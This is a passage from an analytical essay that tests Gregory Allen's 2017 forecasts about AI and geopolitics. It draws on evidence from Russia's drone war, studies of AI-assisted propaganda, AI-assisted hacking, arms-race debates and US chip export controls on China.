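Such weapons are still the exception. T2COM calls Russia's deployment of AI weapons "varied, but insufficient," and finds that on the battlefield the army has used AI mainly to analyze data. One of Russia's best answers to jamming is a drone that contains no AI and unrolls an optical fiber up to 50 kilometers long behind it, so there is no radio signal to jam. Russia has also become more practical in its software. CSIS finds that it now puts less effort into one command system for the whole military and more into programs for particular battlefield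 tasks, such as coordinating drones.

The hacking analogy leaves out the supply chain. T2COM cites an estimate that Russia used Chinese parts and designs to build as many as two million small drones in 2025, and Russia's long-range Shahed drones began as an Iranian design. Allen was right that a country can exploit a technology it did not invent. But to build drones, Russia needed a continuing supply of goods from abroad, which gives its suppliers some power over it.

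Sadly, Allen was right to emphasize ruthlessness. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that Russian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson province were crimes against humanity. The pilots could see on their screens whom they were attacking. The attacks required cheap drones and people willing to use them on civilians, but no progress in AI.

### Russian propaganda made with AI

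Allen feared that AI could help Putin's intelligence services release "a flood of propaganda and strategic deception" that would be the most effective in history. He cited the University of Washington's lip-matching software as evidence of what was coming, but wrongly said that it could also imitate voices.

AI has increased the volume of Russian propaganda. Russian networks now use language models and deepfakes in campaigns abroad, according to T2COM. The clearest evidence on volume comes from Morgan Wack and three colleagues, who studied a propaganda site with Russian ties before and after it began using a language model in 2023. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

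Josh Goldstein and colleagues found a similar result in a 2024 study of more than 8,000 Americans. They gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, examples of real Russian and Iranian propaganda and asked it for new articles. About 24% of the people who read no article agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 47% of those who read the originals and 44% of those who read GPT-3's versions. This is a large effect for one article. But the researchers gave people the text and asked for their opinions right away, while a real campaign has to find readers and compete with everything else they see.

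Propagandists using AI have struggled to find readers. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that the covert campaigns it had caught using its models, two of them Russian, had not meaningfully increased their audience by doing so. Even the Russian operation of 2016, which in Allen's words "brought chaos" to the American election, had a narrow reach on Twitter. Gregory Eady and colleagues found in 2023 that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to its posts, with no measurable link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. They could not test other platforms or the effect of the hacked emails. Today's models write far better than GPT-3, so AI propaganda may yet become more persuasive. Allen was right about the flood of AI propaganda, but the evidence so far doesn't support the idea that it is the most effective in history.

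### Do authoritarian states gain most?

Allen thought AI would especially help governments willing to ignore the law, and that Putin, facing a shrinking population and a declining economy, would want a technology that puts more power in fewer hands. Ukraine doesn't fit this view well. It is smaller and poorer than Russia and has an elected government, yet it is now the world's largest producer of tactical and long-range drones, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot*. Ukraine created a separate military branch for drones in 2024, and Putin ordered one for Russia in autumn 2025.

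Ukraine also seems well ahead in ground robots. The Public's *The robot revolution*, citing Politico, says that more than 200 manufacturers have delivered about 15,000 in a year and that Ukraine hopes to replace 30% of its frontline troops with machines. The comparison with Russia's several hundred is rough, because the figures cover different periods and the two countries may count different things as robots.

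Part of the explanation is how the two armies learn. T2COM finds that Russian military culture resists ideas from below, while Ukrainian start-ups have shown how quickly AI weapons can spread. But Russia catches up. A presentation by the Russian think tank CSR North-West (2026) describes the result as parity, because both sides can use the same civilian technology and a new solution is out of date within weeks or months. William Welser of the RAND Corporation raised this possibility in 2017, when he told TechNewsWorld that a leader in AI might be unable to stop others from copying it quickly, and would have only "a very short first-mover advantage."

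Allen had told Axios that any country or armed group would one day be able to buy precise long-range drones, and gave this as a reason to fear Russia. He did not draw the further conclusion that the countries Russia attacks could buy them too.

One war cannot show that democracies gain more from AI than dictatorships do. Ukraine is fighting for its survival with Western money and intelligence, and its factories depend heavily on Chinese parts. Ukraine's record is still evidence against the idea that a willingness to break the law is the main advantage. AI has not let Putin rely on fewer people either, since Russia still sends large numbers of infantry into assaults with heavy casualties. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service reports that the Russian government now plans to train a million drone specialists by 2030 and to teach about drones in three quarters of the country's schools.

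## Does leading in AI give a country power over others?

Russia found military uses for AI without leading in it, so it is unclear how much a country gains by leading. Allen's comparison of AI with aircraft and nuclear weapons suggests the gain is large. The Belfer report explains the comparison much more fully than the CNN article does, and parts of that explanation count against the idea that whoever masters AI will run the world.

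### Five measures of a dangerous technology

Allen and Chan rated nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology, and then AI, on five properties that affect how well a government can manage each technology.

| Measure | Rating of AI in 2017 | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive potential | High | AI could make weapons and espionage far more effective |
| Cost | Varied, potentially low | Leading research is expensive, but copying software costs almost nothing |
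| Complexity | Varied, potentially low | Inventing a method takes rare experts, while using a finished one takes much less skill |
| Civilian overlap | High | Companies and armies want much of the same software |
| Difficulty of monitoring | High | Software development leaves few physical signs |

A nuclear bomb program costs billions, needs rare skills and depends on plants that satellites can photograph. Hacking tools are cheap and easy to hide, but cyberattacks so far have been far less destructive than a nuclear bomb. Allen and Chan called AI a possible worst case because it might be very destructive as well as cheap, simple and hard to detect. To illustrate the overlap between civilian and military AI, Allen wrote that December that a Chinese test site for autonomous vehicles might try out a luxury car one week and a self-driving tank the next.

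These measures show how hard a technology is to control, not how much its leader gains. If AI is cheap, simple and easy to hide, the leader will struggle to keep it from others. The ratings for cost and complexity also cover everything from a large laboratory to a hobbyist's drone, so we can't tell from them who benefits most.

### Can a leader stay ahead?

Another part of the Belfer report supports the CNN headline much better. In one scenario, a country's lead in AI keeps growing because better AI speeds up research, which in turn produces better AI.

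Whether a country's lead in AI grows depends on how quickly rivals can copy it. Suppose the lead would grow by 30% a year without copying, but copying closes 10% of the gap each year. After a year the lead is 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17 times its original size, so it keeps growing. If copying closes 40% of the gap instead, the result is 1.3 × 0.6 = 0.78, and the lead shrinks by 22% a year. These numbers are illustrative, but Allen and Chan gave reasons to expect both fast growth and fast copying.

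In 2017, Bill Welser of RAND predicted that the first mover's advantage in AI would be short because others would copy its work. He told TechNewsWorld that once an AI application appears in one sector or place, "it quickly flows to others." This was a fair description when AI researchers published most of their methods. Leading American companies have since become more secretive, and in 2023 OpenAI declined to reveal even the size of its model GPT-4. But secrecy does not stop distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer gets some of the stronger model's ability without seeing its code.

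The idea that a lead in AI could reinforce itself has become important in American policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) treats this process, known as recursive self-improvement, as central to the debate over chip exports. Officials who expect it to happen soon have a strong reason to deny chips to rivals now, since even a lead of a few months might become permanent. They have much less reason to accept the drawbacks of doing so if they expect rivals to keep copying the leader.

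### Automated hacking

Hacking is a good test of these arguments because Allen and Chan expected criminals to be able to buy largely automated intrusions one day. There was little evidence for this when they wrote. In August 2016, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had held a contest in which seven programs attacked one another and repaired their own flaws without human help. The winner, Mayhem, then finished last in a contest against human teams.

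Much of a skilled intrusion is patient, repetitive work. An intruder looks for an exposed computer with a known flaw, gets in, searches for passwords and uses them to reach other computers. Most attempts fail, and every failure takes up an expert's time, so skilled groups concentrate on valuable targets. If software can make another attempt for a few cents, a small hospital or a town council becomes worth attacking too.

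On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

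Allen and Chan were therefore right that AI would make hacking cheaper, and the attackers did not need to lead in AI to benefit. They used open models that were months behind the best, or the leading companies' own products. This is strong evidence that AI's benefits spread to the weak, though harassing thousands of badly defended networks falls far short of the power of a state. The leading country also keeps one advantage, which is that its defenders can use the strongest models to look for flaws before attackers have anything as good. This helps if the owners of the software install the repairs.

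### More like electricity than a weapon

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks comparing AI to a weapon is a mistake. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), he called AI "an enabler, much like electricity and the combustion engine." An engine can power a tank or an ambulance, and its effect on a war depends on what each army builds with it.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz argued that military AI would spread quickly if armies could adapt it from commercial products. Otherwise, the United States and China might gain a more lasting advantage as first movers. Either way, he expected AI's impact to depend at least as much on how people and organizations adopted it as on the technology itself.

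The history of aircraft, Allen's own comparison, supports Horowitz. The Wright brothers were American, but American pilots fighting in France in 1918 flew mostly French aircraft, because France had built an aircraft industry and the United States had not. Nuclear weapons are better evidence that leading in a technology gives a country power over others, but the American monopoly lasted only from 1945 to 1949 and did not get the Soviet army out of Eastern Europe. Both technologies transformed war, as Allen said, but neither let the country that had it first run the world.

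Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, makes a similar argument about economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks the country that spreads a technology useful to many industries most widely at home gains the most from it in the long run. The United States overtook Britain as an industrial power partly by training large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips in the 1980s, but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely through the economy. So although the spread of a technology to other countries weakens the leader, as Welser said, the leader turns its lead into power by spreading the technology through its own economy. Ding has also argued that China is much better at producing new research than at spreading technology through its economy.

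Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation also expected the real contest to be economic. He told TechNewsWorld in 2017 that automated weapons might not bring "a huge amount of military superiority," because winning is hard in many environments anyway.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. This seems right for a health ministry that takes three years to buy new software, because it gains little from getting the world's best model six months early. It seems less right for criminals, who don't have to follow procurement rules, or for Ukrainian drone units, which change their equipment within weeks. If institutions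 are the bottleneck, large and orderly states may for a time benefit from AI more slowly than the people who attack them.

### Is there an AI arms race?

Allen and Chan thought some arms races are unavoidable, but others disliked the phrase. Two weeks after the CNN article, Lawfare's *Great Power Competition and the AI Revolution* (2017) described talk of killer robots and an arms race as "often hyperbole", but agreed that AI could upset the military balance. Paul Scharre, who worked at the same think tank as Allen, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race. He worried more that officials who believed in a race would cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems.

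Allen heard similar worries in China, which he visited four times in the second half of 2018. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, Allen (2019) reports that one official feared AI would make states more willing to attack, because they would risk fewer of their own soldiers. A scholar at a Chinese military think tank favored something like arms control but doubted that it would work, since AI is "low-cost" and "cannot be monitored easily." The Belfer report had reached almost the same conclusion. The similarity may not be a coincidence, because Chinese officials read American think-tank reports closely, and a Chinese government institute summarized the Belfer report in a white paper in September 2018.

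China was meanwhile selling armed drones abroad. The manufacturer Ziyan had sold the United Arab Emirates a small helicopter, the Blowfish A2, which it advertised as capable of autonomous precision strikes. Zeng Yi, an executive at a large Chinese arms company, predicted, prematurely, that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. Allen did not think the officials were necessarily insincere. He wrote that "lamenting arms race dynamics while aggressively participating in them" is common in the history of international relations.

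By December 2025 Allen was comparing AI with the space race instead. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, he put the cost of the Apollo program at $326 billion in today's money, spread over 13 years. Five American companies were expected to spend more than $450 billion on AI in 2026 alone. These figures support Scharre's objection, because most of the AI spending comes from companies that want customers, and a treaty between armies would hardly affect that spending.

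### Allen turns to chips

In December 2017, Allen warned about Chinese dominance of AI. He was impressed by Beijing's determination and money, and compared its AI plan to a 2014 semiconductor plan that ultimately received $150 billion. His visits to China gave him a more mixed picture. Chinese executives and officials thought China had largely caught up in research and products, but they worried about its shortage of top researchers and its dependence on foreign software and chips.

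China had good reason to worry about chips. In 2018, American export restrictions took ZTE, a large Chinese electronics company, from profit to the edge of bankruptcy. Allen predicted that, apart from military AI, semiconductors would probably be the next focus of competition between countries. His forecast was a good one, and he made it more than three years before the United States imposed broad controls on AI chips.

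He was less successful in predicting who would benefit. He thought China had strong prospects in AI chips because chips designed for AI could perform well even when a factory used older equipment. His example was Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, which used a 28-nanometer process that was already widely available in China. (Lower numbers indicate newer processes, which fit more circuitry onto a chip.) Google had reported that this chip was 15 to 30 times faster than ordinary graphics chips of the time. However, it could run finished AI programs but not train new ones, and training the largest models turned out to require huge numbers of the most advanced chips.

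Allen's advice changed as well. In 2019 he wrote that American leaders had more power over their own country's competitiveness than over China's and "should prioritize accordingly." In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machinery to make them. Allen's analysis for CSIS, *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), described the policy as "strangling with an intent to kill." He explained that it also covered chip design software and parts for the machinery, so a buyer who lost access to Nvidia's chips would find it hard to make a substitute.

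Allen has since defended the controls but criticized how the US government carried them out. In his 2025 testimony, he called the difference in computing resources "almost certainly the largest single advantage" that the United States had over China. He thought that without the controls, the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China. He quoted Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who said that money had never been its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Liang also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power for the same results, because they had to use a weaker version of Nvidia's chip. A company that wants the bans lifted may exaggerate their effect, but it also has a reason to understate it, to reassure investors.

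Allen disagreed with the main argument against the controls, which is that they push China to build its own industry. He said China was going to do this anyway. It came to dominate solar cells without any American controls on the equipment, and Tesla helped build up the Chinese suppliers that now serve its competitors. He also asked the senators to imagine selling nuclear submarines to China. The sales would bring in money for American research, but China would copy the submarines and keep funding its own.

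The submarine example supports Allen's argument less than he wanted, because only navies buy nuclear submarines, while most AI chips do civilian work and a chipmaker needs large sales to pay for its next design. Castro (2026), in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, warns that sweeping new restrictions could weaken American chip companies and help their Chinese competitors. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership without sustained investment at home. Allen gave similar advice in 2019. He no longer expects to change China's goals, and wants the controls to make achieving them "as expensive and complicated as possible."

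### Did Allen contradict the Belfer report?

The Belfer report described AI as potentially cheap and leaving few physical signs. Chip controls make sense only if AI depends on a physical input that is scarce enough to withhold and visible enough to track. Changes in AI explain most of Allen's apparent reversal.

In June 2017 Google's researchers trained the largest version of their first transformer in three and a half days on eight chips. Nobody could have detected that from outside the building. By March 2025, according to Allen, the largest single cluster contained more than 200,000 AI chips, and leading chips sold for $25,000 to $60,000 each, so the chips alone would cost between $5 billion and $12 billion. A cluster of that size needs as much electricity as a city and is easy to see from space.

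The old ratings are still right about finished models. Once a company releases a small model for anyone to download, a hacker can run it on an ordinary computer. Chip controls can slow a rival state, because training the strongest models is expensive and visible, but they do almost nothing to stop the criminals in the British report from using slightly weaker models, which is cheap and hard to detect. Governments may try to address this by restricting the models. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS writes that Beijing drafted export controls in 2026 that could end its long support for open models.

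Even the chips have been hard to track. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes senators pressing Nvidia's chief executive on the subject on 3 December. A satellite can find a data center but cannot show who owns the chips inside or who is using them over the internet. The 2017 pessimism about monitoring was therefore partly justified, even for the largest projects.

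### How far ahead is the United States?

In late 2026 the strongest public models are American, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, repeats a CNBC report that the gap could widen through 2027 because of tighter limits on access to Nvidia chips and new efforts to stop distillation. A November 2026 Commerce Department rule restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centers (Kurland, 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). The Business Times cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, expects to need a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it loses this access entirely.

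In January 2026 the Trump administration allowed sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip, which it had previously blocked. CNAS (2026) estimated that China could buy up to 850,000 of them under the new rule. China is also making more of its own chips. According to AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Chinese factories are starting to produce chips close to the leading edge with older machines, and could print millions of the main components for AI chips this year. Allen's 2019 optimism about older equipment may therefore prove early rather than wrong. The components still need advanced memory and packaging, which FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026) calls difficult problems for China.

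The same advocacy group, FDD Action, estimates that Chinese models' share of AI use worldwide, measured by the amount of text they process, rose from about 1% in 2025 to about 30% in 2026. The group wants stricter controls, so it has a reason to stress China's progress. If the figure is roughly right, a country can be months behind in quality and still win a large share of the world's users with models that are good enough and cheap. On Ding's view of power, that share might matter more than which country has the best models.

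The American lead gives Washington some direct power over other countries because it can withhold technology from them. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* traces how US controls spread from chips to chipmaking machines, then to cloud computing, and in 2026 to Anthropic's most advanced models, which the government briefly stopped foreigners from using. Other countries can also withhold goods. When China announced sweeping controls on rare-earth minerals in October 2025, the two governments agreed within weeks to suspend some of their restrictions on each other. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chip controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

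Allen remains more worried than most of these critics. On 2 December 2026 he told NPR that advanced American chips reaching China could threaten American military superiority (Martin and Al-Waheidi, 2026, *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert*).
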